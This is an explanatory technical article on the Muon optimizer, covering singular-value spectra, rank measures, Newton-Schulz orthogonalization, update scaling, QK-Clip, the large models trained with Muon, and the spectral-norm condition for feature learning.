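# Muon, spectral-norm scaling and the singular values of trained weights

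## Singular values, spectra and the optimizers compared

Muon is an optimizer, an algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights step by step during training to reduce its loss, a measure of its error. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Muon works on each weight matrix as a whole, while older optimizers handle the weights as a long list of separate numbers. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon needed only about 52% of the training computation of AdamW, the standard optimizer, to reach the same loss. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a post about computing Muon's steps faster, Muon is becoming the optimizer of choice for leading language models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.

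A related body of theory, spectral-norm scaling, gives rules for how large weights and their updates should be as a network gets wider. Both Muon and these rules concern singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches or shrinks its input along particular directions. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks have learned and how they compute, are also interested in singular values because they can calculate them from the weights without running the network. Muon evens out the singular values of every update, so it might also change what these researchers find in the trained weights.

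### A weight matrix as a map

A neural network layer takes in a vector of numbers $x$, its input activations, and computes its output mostly by multiplying $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $x$ has $n$ entries and $W$ is $m \times n$, the product $Wx$ has $m$ entries. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, stacks many blocks, each with several such matrices. The query, key, value and output matrices are used in attention, which moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward matrices then process each position separately.

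Every matrix has a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. Both sets are called singular vectors. Each piece takes the input's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$, so $Wv_i = \sigma_i u_i$. The spectrum of the matrix is the list of its singular values, largest first, and it is flat when they are nearly equal.

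Three norms summarize the size of a matrix in terms of its spectrum. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2 = \sigma_1$ is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$ equals the length of all the matrix's entries taken as one long vector. The nuclear norm $\|W\|_{\mathrm{nuc}} = \sum_i \sigma_i$ is the plain sum. For a matrix with the spectrum (10, 5, 1, 1) they come to 10, about 11.3 and 17. (Papers on this subject attach the symbol $\|\cdot\|_*$ to different norms, so it pays to check which one an author means.)

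If a matrix has only one nonzero singular value, all three norms agree. If it has $r$ nonzero singular values, all equal to $s$, the spectral norm is $s$, the Frobenius norm is $s\sqrt{r}$ and the nuclear norm is $sr$. The gaps between the norms therefore indicate how many directions contribute substantially to the matrix, which is why most of the measures below are ratios of norms.

### Counting the directions that matter

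The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. Rank is nearly useless for describing trained weights, because a singular value of $10^{-10}$ counts as much as one of 10. Researchers instead use counts that depend on the relative sizes of the singular values. Each equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and $r$ when $r$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero.

Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. Since the spectral norm is the largest singular value, one dominant direction is enough to bring stable rank close to 1. Nuclear rank is the squared nuclear norm divided by the squared Frobenius norm, and many small singular values can together raise it noticeably. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025) introduced the term "nuclear rank" to describe how spread out a gradient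 is.

Effective rank is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the singular values, after dividing them by their sum so that they form a probability distribution. The entropy is high when the shares are even, and the exponential converts it to a count of directions. Roy and Vetterli proposed this measure in *The Effective Rank* (2007), using unsquared singular values. They also remarked that most of the properties they proved still hold, with minor modifications, under other normalizations. Many later authors square the singular values first.

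| Measure | Formula | Value for (10, 5, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | $\sum\sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$ | 127/100 = 1.27 |
| Effective rank, squared values | $\exp(-\sum q_i \ln q_i)$, with $q_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum\sigma_j^2$ | 1.79 |
| Nuclear rank | $(\sum\sigma_i)^2 / \sum\sigma_i^2$ | 289/127 = 2.28 |
| Effective rank, plain values | $\exp(-\sum p_i \ln p_i)$, with $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum\sigma_j$ | 2.73 |
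| Normalized SVD entropy, squared values | $-\sum q_i \ln q_i / \ln n$, with $n$ singular values | 0.42 |
| Top-$k$ energy | $\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2 / \sum\sigma_i^2$ | 0.79 for $k=1$, 0.98 for $k=2$ |

The four rank measures satisfy the same inequalities for every matrix. Each is the exponential of a Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order. A higher order gives the largest shares more weight, and the entropy never rises as the order increases. On the shares of the squared singular values, $q_i$, stable rank has order infinity, effective rank has order 1 and nuclear rank has order 1/2. On the shares of the plain singular values, $p_i$, nuclear rank has order 2 and effective rank has order 1. Therefore stable rank ≤ effective rank from squares ≤ nuclear rank ≤ effective rank from plain values ≤ ordinary rank.

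The measures can still disagree about which of two matrices is flatter. A matrix with singular values (10, 3, 3, 2) has a stable rank of 1.22, a little below the 1.27 of (10, 5, 1, 1), but a nuclear rank of 2.66 against 2.28, so it is flatter only by nuclear rank. Anyone reporting that one optimizer yields "higher rank" weights than another therefore needs to name the measure.

Papers that report "effective rank" may define it differently. kexue.fm's *Effective Rank of a Matrix*, a post by one of the developers of Moonlight (the model that Liu and colleagues trained with Muon), notes that there is no single agreed definition and that versions using plain and squared singular values are both common. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, cite Roy and Vetterli for the definition but square the singular values. Stupariu and Manolache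 (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, cite the same source and use plain values, as does *Muon$^p$* (2026). On the example spectrum, the effective rank is 1.79 with squared values and about 50% higher, 2.73, with plain values. This doesn't affect comparisons between optimizers within one paper, but it makes most comparisons of absolute numbers across papers unreliable.

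Normalized measures are also easy to misread. *NuMuon* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) divides stable rank by the matrix's largest possible rank, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues report normalized SVD entropy, which also lies between 0 and 1 but on a logarithmic scale. For a matrix with 4,096 singular values, a gap of 0.05 in normalized entropy corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in effective rank, so curves that look close on a plot can describe quite different spectra. The weights, gradient, momentum, update and activations each have their own spectrum, so it also matters which of these an author measured.

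### The update rules of SGD, Adam and Muon

At each step of training, the computer evaluates the loss on a small random batch of data and calculates the gradient $G_t$, a matrix of the same shape as $W$. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes with the corresponding weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights a small distance against the gradient. With momentum, it moves them against a running accumulation of past gradients:

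$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta M_t.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$, somewhat below 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. (Some versions multiply $G_t$ by $1-\mu$, which in the long run only rescales $M_t$.) SGD's update keeps the relative sizes of the momentum's singular values. If the largest singular value of $M_t$ is ten times the next, the weights move ten times as far along the first singular direction as along the second.

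Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, gives every individual weight its own step size. It keeps one running average of the gradient and another of its square, and it does all the arithmetic entry by entry:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2,$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

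The vector $\theta$ holds the weights and $g_t$ is their gradient. Both averages start at zero, and the hatted versions correct for the resulting bias in the early steps. Kingma and Ba suggest $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Multiplying all gradients by a constant has almost no effect on the update, because the constant cancels in the ratio. Ordinarily, no weight moves by much more than $\alpha$ in one step. AdamW, the variant used in most comparisons with Muon, also shrinks the weights by a small fraction at each step, which is called weight decay.

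Before updating each hidden layer's weights, Muon takes SGD's momentum matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to about one, keeping the singular vectors the same. It does this with a short calculation called a Newton-Schulz iteration.

Adam's effect on the spectrum is harder to state than that of SGD or Muon, since Adam never looks at the matrix as a matrix. Theorists often switch off its averages ($\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$), as Wang and colleagues do, and then each entry of the step is just the sign of the corresponding gradient entry. Two small gradients are enough to see what can happen:

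$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both have singular values 3 and 1. Taking signs turns the left one into the identity matrix, whose spectrum (1, 1) is flat, and the right one into a matrix of ones, whose spectrum (2, 0) is as concentrated as possible. Orthogonalizing gives the identity in both cases. Adam's running averages soften the sign function, and real gradients are messier, but whether Adam flattens or sharpens an update still depends on how the update's singular vectors line up with the coordinate axes. Davis and Drusvyatskiy accordingly group SGD and Adam together as ordinary gradient steps with rescalings that take little compute, and treat Muon as a different kind of step that acts on the spectrum itself.

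### The spectrum of an untrained matrix

Before training, programmers usually fill a weight matrix with independent random numbers, say Gaussian ones with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Such a matrix has no preferred direction, so one might guess that its spectrum is flat. It isn't. As an $m \times n$ random matrix grows (take $m \le n$), the histogram of its singular values settles into a fixed shape, the Marchenko-Pastur law, between two sharp edges:

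$$s\sqrt{n}\left(1 - \sqrt{m/n}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt{n}\left(1 + \sqrt{m/n}\right).$$

For a square matrix, the lower edge is zero and the upper edge is $2s\sqrt{n}$. The matrix's squared Frobenius norm is close to $s^2n^2$, the number of entries times their variance, and its squared spectral norm is close to $4s^2n$. The stable rank is therefore about $n/4$. A matrix four times as long as it is wide, a common shape in feed-forward layers, has a stable rank of about 4/9 of its smaller side.

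The same law determines the other measures. For a large square Gaussian matrix, the effective rank is about $0.61n$ when computed from squared singular values and $0.81n$ when computed from the singular values themselves, and the nuclear rank is about $0.72n$. At $n = 4{,}096$, such a matrix has a normalized SVD entropy of 0.94 but a normalized stable rank of 0.25. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a rich set of features, because a matrix that training has barely changed also has a high rank. A stable rank well above $n/4$ in a square matrix would be more surprising, because something in training would have had to make the singular values more even than those of a random matrix.

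Interpretability researchers use this baseline to find learned structure without any data. Chance almost never puts a singular value far above the upper edge, so when a trained matrix has one there, they infer that training created it and treat its singular vectors as candidates for something the network has learned. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) made this comparison for three language models, Bert, Pythia and Llama-8B. Query matrices had clear outliers above the random band, while attention-output matrices stayed much closer to it. To test whether the outliers were related to the data, the paper compared the matrices' input directions with the principal directions of the incoming activations. In one feed-forward matrix of Bert, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for the outliers and dropped considerably inside the band. The best match among 768 random directions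 in a 768-dimensional space would reach only a little over 0.1, so this is strong evidence that the outliers are related to the data, though it doesn't show what a direction means. Some matrices also had outliers with raised overlap at the bottom of the spectrum, and removing the smallest singular values after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) hurt performance significantly.

All of this depends on training changing the weights unevenly, so that the directions that matter move out of the random band and the rest stay in it. SGD contributes to this unevenness by moving the weights furthest along whichever direction dominates the momentum. Muon moves them about equally far along every direction the momentum contains, including those along which SGD would hardly move them. Do learned directions still stand out from the noise under Muon?

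## How Muon computes an orthogonalized update

Whether learned directions still stand out depends first on how close to equal the singular values of Muon's updates are. The Newton-Schulz iteration makes them only approximately equal. Most singular values of a finished update lie between 0.7 and 1.2, and those of very weak directions can be well below 0.7.

### One step of the algorithm

For an $m \times n$ weight matrix $W$ with gradient $G_t$, the version of Muon that large models use looks like this:

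$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$$

$$X_0 = \frac{\mu M_t + G_t}{\|\mu M_t + G_t\|_F}$$

$$X_k = aX_{k-1} + b\,(X_{k-1}X_{k-1}^\top)X_{k-1} + c\,(X_{k-1}X_{k-1}^\top)^2X_{k-1}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,5$$

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\left(0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}\;X_5 + \lambda W_t\right)$$

The first line is SGD's momentum, usually with $\mu = 0.95$. The second line adds the current gradient once more, which is known as Nesterov momentum. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Muon* that it worked slightly better than ordinary momentum in every case they tried. Dividing by the Frobenius norm removes the overall size of the gradient and guarantees that no singular value exceeds 1, because a matrix's largest singular value is never greater than its Frobenius norm.

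The third line is the Newton-Schulz iteration, with $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. The last line rescales the result, takes the step and applies weight decay of strength $\lambda$. The original Muon had no weight decay and rescaled the result differently.

A full SVD would give the exact answer, but it is far too slow to run at every training step. Newton-Schulz needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, and it works in a 16-bit number format. Jordan and colleagues estimate that it adds less than 1% to the arithmetic of a typical language model's training run. Muon also uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. Its main inconvenience is that it needs the whole gradient matrix in one place, while large training runs split matrices across many GPUs. The distributed version by Liu and colleagues gathers the pieces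 first and needs at most 1.25 times as much communication as AdamW.

### What the polynomial does to each singular value

Suppose $X = USV^\top$ is the SVD of the matrix going into an iteration. The columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so $U^\top U$ and $V^\top V$ are identity matrices and drop out of the products: $XX^\top X = US^3V^\top$ and $(XX^\top)^2X = US^5V^\top$. The iteration therefore gives

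$$aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X = U\left(aS + bS^3 + cS^5\right)V^\top.$$

The singular vectors stay the same, and each singular value $s$ becomes

$$p(s) = 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5,$$

regardless of what the other singular values are. When $s$ is small, the cubic and quintic terms are negligible and each iteration multiplies $s$ by about 3.44. The table follows six starting values through five iterations.

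| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.118 | 0.400 | 1.093 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.0034 | 0.0119 | 0.041 | 0.140 | 0.47 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0041 | 0.014 | 0.048 |

Five iterations map a singular value of 0.01 to 0.70, the same as a singular value of 1, so a hundredfold difference disappears. But they map 0.001 to only 0.47, and 0.0001 to 0.048. They can magnify a singular value by at most $3.4445^5 \approx 485$, so values that start below about 0.0015 remain smaller than the others.

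After the normalization, the squared singular values add up to 1, so their root-mean-square in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is 1/64, or about 0.016. The 0.0015 threshold for falling short is about a tenth of that, which is not very extreme. When a few directions hold most of the momentum, many of the others could be below it. Muon still boosts these weaker directions enormously relative to SGD, but it doesn't fully equalize them.

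The stronger directions never settle at exactly 1 either. The polynomial leaves $s = 0.868$ unchanged, but its slope there is about −1.6, so it pushes nearby values away, and they keep moving between 0.68 and 1.20 however many iterations one runs. Jordan and colleagues accepted this because they wanted $a$, which determines how fast small singular values grow, to be as large as possible. They found that errors of up to about 0.3 in the final values did not hurt the training loss. Liu and colleagues likewise found that ten iterations gave a more accurate result than five but not a better model. *What's Muon?*, a blog post that criticizes the noise these coefficients introduce, explains that precision matters so little because every step between the original gradient and its exactly orthogonalized version is also a good descent direction.

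*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) nevertheless uses a more precise scheme, with eight iterations using the usual coefficients followed by two using $(2, -1.5, 0.5)$. The second polynomial has a slope of zero at 1, so values close to 1 converge to 1 very quickly. The ten iterations bring all six starting values in the table, including 0.0001, to within about 0.2% of 1. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that five iterations are still the common choice elsewhere. Two models trained with Muon can therefore differ a lot in how far their weights move along the weakest directions.

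Adam's updates are much less even than those of either version. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* compares the spread of singular values in the updates of several optimizers. Muon's singular values were almost exactly one, while Adam's had a spread of around 12. Adam can flatten an update in principle, but in this experiment it did so far less than Muon.

### Orthogonalization as steepest descent

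The exact step $UV^\top$ also has a justification that doesn't mention singular values at the outset. If an optimizer changes $W$ by a small matrix $\Delta$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\langle G, \Delta\rangle = \sum_{ij} G_{ij}\Delta_{ij}.$$

The goal is to choose the $\Delta$ that makes this as negative as possible. The problem has a solution only if the size of $\Delta$ is limited, and that solution depends on how one measures size.

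Suppose the limit is on the spectral norm, $\|\Delta\|_2 \le \eta$, so that the update cannot change the layer's output by more than $\eta$ times the length of the input. Inserting the SVD of the gradient, $G = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, gives

$$\langle G, \Delta\rangle = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i^\top \Delta v_i.$$

Both $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length 1, so each $u_i^\top \Delta v_i$ is at least $-\eta$, and the sum is at least $-\eta\sum_i\sigma_i = -\eta\|G\|_{\mathrm{nuc}}$. The choice $\Delta = -\eta UV^\top$ reaches this bound because it makes every $u_i^\top\Delta v_i$ equal to $-\eta$. The constraint limits only the largest stretch, so an update that already stretches one direction by $\eta$ can lower the sum further by stretching every perpendicular direction by $\eta$ too.

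Other limits lead to other optimizers. If the limit is on the Frobenius norm of $\Delta$, a larger step in one direction leaves less room for the others, and the best step is proportional to $G$, which is SGD with a normalized step length. If the limit is on the largest entry of $\Delta$, each entry can be set separately, and its best value is $-\eta$ times the sign of the corresponding gradient entry, which is Adam without its running averages.

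For example, the gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. When all three steps are scaled to have spectral norm $\eta$, the orthogonalized step lowers the loss by about $4\eta$, the SGD step by $3.33\eta$ and the sign step by $3\eta$.

Muon does best in this comparison because the comparison holds the spectral norm fixed. If the largest entry is held fixed instead, sign descent does best. The derivation explains what Muon does, but whether that is a good idea depends on whether the spectral norm is the right thing to limit. Liu and colleagues argue that it is, because a weight matrix acts as an operator on vectors whose ordinary length matters. The actual algorithm departs from the derivation by orthogonalizing the momentum instead of the current gradient, and by doing so only approximately.

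### The parameters that stay on Adam

Every large "Muon-trained" model uses Muon for only some of its parameters. Orthogonalization doesn't make sense for vectors, so AdamW updates the biases and the scale factors in normalization layers. AdamW also updates two large matrices, the embedding, which converts each token of text to a vector, and the output head, which converts the final vector to a score for each possible next token. Jordan and colleagues found that AdamW works better for both. They say that theory predicts a difference for the embedding, whose input picks out a single token, but that their evidence for the output head is only empirical. In DeepSeek-V4, AdamW updates the embedding, the output head, the normalization weights and some small biases and gating factors, and Muon updates everything else.

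This split matters when studying Muon through a model's weights, because the spectrum of the embedding or output head is a product of Adam, even in a model like Kimi K2. Researchers also often interpret a direction in a hidden matrix by checking which tokens it promotes through the output head, so their reading of a Muon-trained direction depends on Adam-trained weights. The assignment of parameters to optimizers may also change between versions of a model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a third optimizer for a new group of parameters called Engram. This optimizer follows Muon's workflow but replaces Newton-Schulz with Sinkhorn balancing, which alternately normalizes the rows and columns of a matrix.

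Developers can also fine-tune a model with a different optimizer from the one they used for pretraining. Liu and colleagues tried all four combinations of Muon and AdamW across the two stages. Using Muon for both gave the best results on the four benchmarks they report, with 68.0% on the math benchmark GSM8K against 62.1% to 64.9% for the other combinations. When the two stages used different optimizers, fine-tuning with Muon had no significant advantage. A released chat model's weights result from all its training stages, so "trained with Muon" is safest as a description of a base model.

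### Weight decay and update size in large models

Jordan and colleagues tested Muon on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and listed as an open question whether it would work above 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues had problems as they scaled up and made two changes.

One was weight decay. Without it, the weights and the outputs of layers kept growing until they left the range in which the 16-bit format is precise. In a test with an 800-million-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, plain Muon was ahead at first, but Muon with weight decay overtook it and finished with a lower loss than both plain Muon and AdamW. (Weight decay also puts a ceiling on how large the singular values of the weights can become.)

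The other change concerned the size of the updates. An orthogonalized $m \times n$ update has $\min(m,n)$ singular values equal to one, so its squared Frobenius norm is $\min(m,n)$. Spread over $mn$ entries, this gives a root-mean-square (RMS) entry of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(m,n)}{mn}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(m,n)}}.$$

A 4,096 × 16,384 feed-forward matrix would therefore get entries half as large as those of a 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix. Multiplying by $\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ removes the dependence on shape, and a factor of 0.2 brings the RMS close to that of AdamW's updates, which Liu and colleagues usually observed to be between 0.2 and 0.4. Developers can then keep the learning rate and weight decay they tuned for AdamW, and use the same settings for the parameters that AdamW still updates.

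Liu and colleagues checked the factor by training small models with update sizes from 0.05 to 0.8. Validation loss was 3.33 at 0.2 and 3.31 at 0.4, but above 3.5 at 0.05 and 0.8. At an update size of 0.2, the entries of the query matrix were about 1.6 times as large as under AdamW, and those of the feed-forward matrix about 1.9 times as large. Because the two optimizers' weights differ in size even when their updates are similar in size, it makes more sense to compare ratios such as stable rank than raw singular values.

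Not all implementations use this scaling. PyTorch's built-in Muon offers three versions: the original rule, which is the default, the one from Liu and colleagues, and a factor of $\sqrt{\text{fan-out}/\text{fan-in}}$ (the ratio of a layer's output width to its input width), which comes from the theory of spectral-norm scaling. DeepSeek-V4 follows Liu and colleagues but uses 0.18 in place of 0.2, according to *MeqMuon* (2026). All these factors multiply a whole update matrix by one number, so they change how fast different matrices learn relative to each other but don't change the relative sizes of the singular values within an update.

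### Exploding attention logits

While preparing to train the much larger Kimi K2, Moonshot AI, the company behind Moonlight, also found that attention logits could grow very large under Muon. An attention logit is the scaled dot product of one token's query vector and another token's key vector, and it determines how much information flows between the two tokens. Each attention head, one of several parallel copies of the attention mechanism, computes its own logits. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a test run with plain Muon on a model with 53 billion parameters, in which the largest logits quickly passed 1,000. Moonshot saw logits of this size more often with Muon than with AdamW, and they often cause sudden jumps in the loss.

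There is a direct connection to the spectrum. For input vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the dot product of query and key is at most

$$\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|\,\|W_q\|_2\,\|W_k\|_2.$$

Transformers normalize the inputs, so the inputs usually can't explode. *QK-Clip*, a post about Moonshot's solution, concludes that exploding logits mean the spectral norms of the query and key matrices are growing out of control.

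The solution, QK-Clip, acts on the weights after each Muon step. For each head, the training program records the largest logit $S_{\max}$ in the batch. If it exceeds a threshold $\tau$ (100 for Kimi K2), the program sets $\gamma = \tau/S_{\max}$ and multiplies the head's query and key weights each by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, which scales its logits by $\gamma$. Moonshot calls the combination of Muon, weight decay, update scaling and QK-Clip "MuonClip". The full run covered 15.5 trillion tokens with no loss spikes. The largest logits rose to 100, stayed there for a while, then came down on their own after about 30% of training.

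Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change how flat its spectrum is, so QK-Clip has little effect on comparisons of spectral shape. Kimi K2 is a partial exception because its heads share the part of the key weights that handles token positions. Moonshot leaves this part unchanged, to avoid affecting every head at once, and multiplies the matching part of the query weights by the full $\gamma$. The query weights of a clipped head therefore shrink unevenly.

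*Motif 3* (2026) reports that sharing caused a worse problem in early experiments. Clipping shrank a shared key matrix faster than training could rebuild it, and its weights drifted toward zero. DeepSeek-V4 normalizes the queries and keys directly, so it does not need clipping.

### Which large models used Muon

Technical reports and announcements confirm Muon for several of the largest models with downloadable weights.

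| Model | Year | Total parameters | Form of Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | 2025 | 16 billion | Five iterations, weight decay, matched update size |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | MuonClip |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 355 billion | Orthogonalizes all attention heads together |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion | Orthogonalizes each attention head separately |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Ten iterations |
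| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Orthogonalizes each attention head separately |

The entries for both GLM models come from *GLM-5* (2026), by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and the entry for Kimi K3 comes from Kimi's 2026 announcement of the model. Motif 3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also used Muon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish this kind of detail about their leading models, so it's unclear how common Muon is among them.

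The main change in 2026 was to orthogonalize each attention head's matrix separately. A query matrix is a stack of smaller matrices, one per head, and orthogonalizing the whole stack makes each head's update depend on the gradients of all the others. The GLM-5 team found that a memory-saving form of attention did worse than the standard form when they trained both with ordinary Muon. Splitting the matrices by head closed most of the gap. The score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 48.9 to 51.8, compared with 53.3 for standard attention, though the GSM8K score fell from 46.2 to 45.0. The attention logits also stayed stable without clipping. DeepSeek's developers also found that the split version performed better, and V4.1-Flash uses it for query and key weights.

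In these models, the update to each head has nearly equal singular values, but the update to the whole query matrix may not. If several heads move along the same input direction, their contributions add up. With $h$ heads, the singular values of the stacked update can lie anywhere between 0 and $\sqrt{h}$, or 8 for 64 heads. Anyone looking for Muon's effect on the attention weights of GLM-5 or Kimi K3 should therefore compute the SVD of each head separately.

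## The spectral-norm condition for feature learning

Muon's derivation limits the spectral norm of an update but doesn't determine how large the limit should be for a layer of a given shape. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) had answered this before Muon existed. The largest singular value of a layer's weights, and of each update to them, should be proportional to $\sqrt{\text{fan-out}/\text{fan-in}}$, where fan-in and fan-out are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs.

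The spectral-norm condition matters in practice because choosing a learning rate for a large model takes so much compute. Essential AI (2025), in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, estimated that trying an 8 × 8 grid of settings on a model with 3.7 billion parameters would take nearly 820,000 device-hours. Developers would rather tune a narrow model and reuse its settings on a wide one, which works only if both train in a similar way.

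### What should stay the same as width grows

Let $h_\ell$ be the vector of activations in layer $\ell$, which has $n_\ell$ units, and let $\Delta h_\ell$ be its change after one training step. Yang and colleagues define feature learning by two requirements on every hidden layer:

$$\|h_\ell\| = \Theta(\sqrt{n_\ell}) \quad\text{and}\quad \|\Delta h_\ell\| = \Theta(\sqrt{n_\ell}).$$

$\Theta(\sqrt{n})$ means that, once $n$ is large, the quantity stays between two fixed positive multiples of $\sqrt{n}$. A vector with $n$ entries of size about 1 has length about $\sqrt{n}$, so typical activations should be of order 1, and a training step should change them by an amount of order 1. Changes of larger order would grow without bound as the network widens, while changes of smaller order would vanish, leaving a very wide network with the random features it started with.

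This notion of feature learning is weaker than the one interpretability researchers usually have in mind, since activations can change a lot without coming to represent anything recognizable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that any reasonable definition has to include theirs.

Their condition for achieving it is

$$\|W_\ell\|_2 = \Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_\ell}{n_{\ell-1}}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \|\Delta W_\ell\|_2 = \Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_\ell}{n_{\ell-1}}}\right).$$

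Later papers often measure vectors by the RMS of their entries instead of their length. The most that $W_\ell$ can stretch a vector by this measure is its RMS operator norm, $\sqrt{n_{\ell-1}/n_\ell}\,\|W_\ell\|_2$, so *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the condition as this norm being $\Theta(1)$. (An appendix of the 2023 paper prints the ratio upside down.) The embedding layer of a language model needs a small correction because its input is a one-hot vector, which has length 1 regardless of vocabulary size.

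### The proof for a linear network

The simplest case is a network without nonlinearities, $h_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1}$, trained for one step of SGD on one example. The proof goes layer by layer, showing that if the activations entering a layer and their changes have the right size, then so do the activations leaving it and their changes.

The upper bound follows from the definition of the spectral norm. No vector gets stretched by more than $\|W_\ell\|_2$, so

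$$\|h_\ell\| \le \|W_\ell\|_2\,\|h_{\ell-1}\| = \Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_\ell}{n_{\ell-1}}}\right)\Theta(\sqrt{n_{\ell-1}}) = \Theta(\sqrt{n_\ell}).$$

The training step changes both the layer's weights and its input, so the change in its output has three parts:

$$\Delta h_\ell = \Delta W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1} + W_\ell\, \Delta h_{\ell-1} + \Delta W_\ell\, \Delta h_{\ell-1}.$$

Each part is a matrix of the prescribed norm times a vector of length $\Theta(\sqrt{n_{\ell-1}})$, so the same bound applies to $\|\Delta h_\ell\|$.

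The activations could still be far smaller than this if the inputs lay along directions that the matrices barely stretch. Random matrix theory rules this out for the initial weights. If the entries are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$, the output has length about $\sigma\sqrt{n_\ell}\,\|h_{\ell-1}\|$, while the spectral norm is about $\sigma(\sqrt{n_\ell} + \sqrt{n_{\ell-1}})$. In a layer with at least as many outputs as inputs, a fixed input is therefore stretched by at least half the maximum amount. In a layer that narrows by a factor of 4, the fraction is about a third, which changes only the constant.

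For the update, the structure of the gradient does the work. On a single example, backpropagation gives

$$\Delta W_\ell = -\eta_\ell\, g_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}^\top,$$

where $g_\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_\ell$. This matrix has only one nonzero singular value, and its input singular vector points along $h_{\ell-1}$ itself. Hence

$$\|\Delta W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}\| = \eta_\ell\,\|g_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell-1}\|^2 = \|\Delta W_\ell\|_2\,\|h_{\ell-1}\|.$$

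The first part of $\Delta h_\ell$ therefore attains the bound. Unless the other two parts cancel it, $\|\Delta h_\ell\|$ is at least of order $\sqrt{n_\ell}$, which completes the step from one layer to the next.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to realistic training by also assuming that updates don't cancel the existing weights or activations, that nonlinearities preserve the activations' order of magnitude, and that the batch size doesn't grow with width. They checked these assumptions in small networks. The last is the most problematic, because the gradient of a batch is a sum of many outer products and can't align perfectly with every input. The argument then depends on the gradient's stable rank staying low. Gupta, Ngom and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Extending μP* that a fixed batch size is often a poor choice, since larger models usually benefit from larger batches.

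Other scalings can also satisfy the definition. For example, training only the first layer and freezing the rest would still change the later activations. The spectral condition is the largest scaling that works, because training blows up as width increases if the weights or updates of any layer exceed it.

### A layer from 1,024 to 4,096 units

For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the target spectral norm is $\sqrt{4096/1024} = 2$. An input with entries of size 1 has length 32. Stretching it by a factor of 2 gives length 64, the length of an output with 4,096 entries of size 1.

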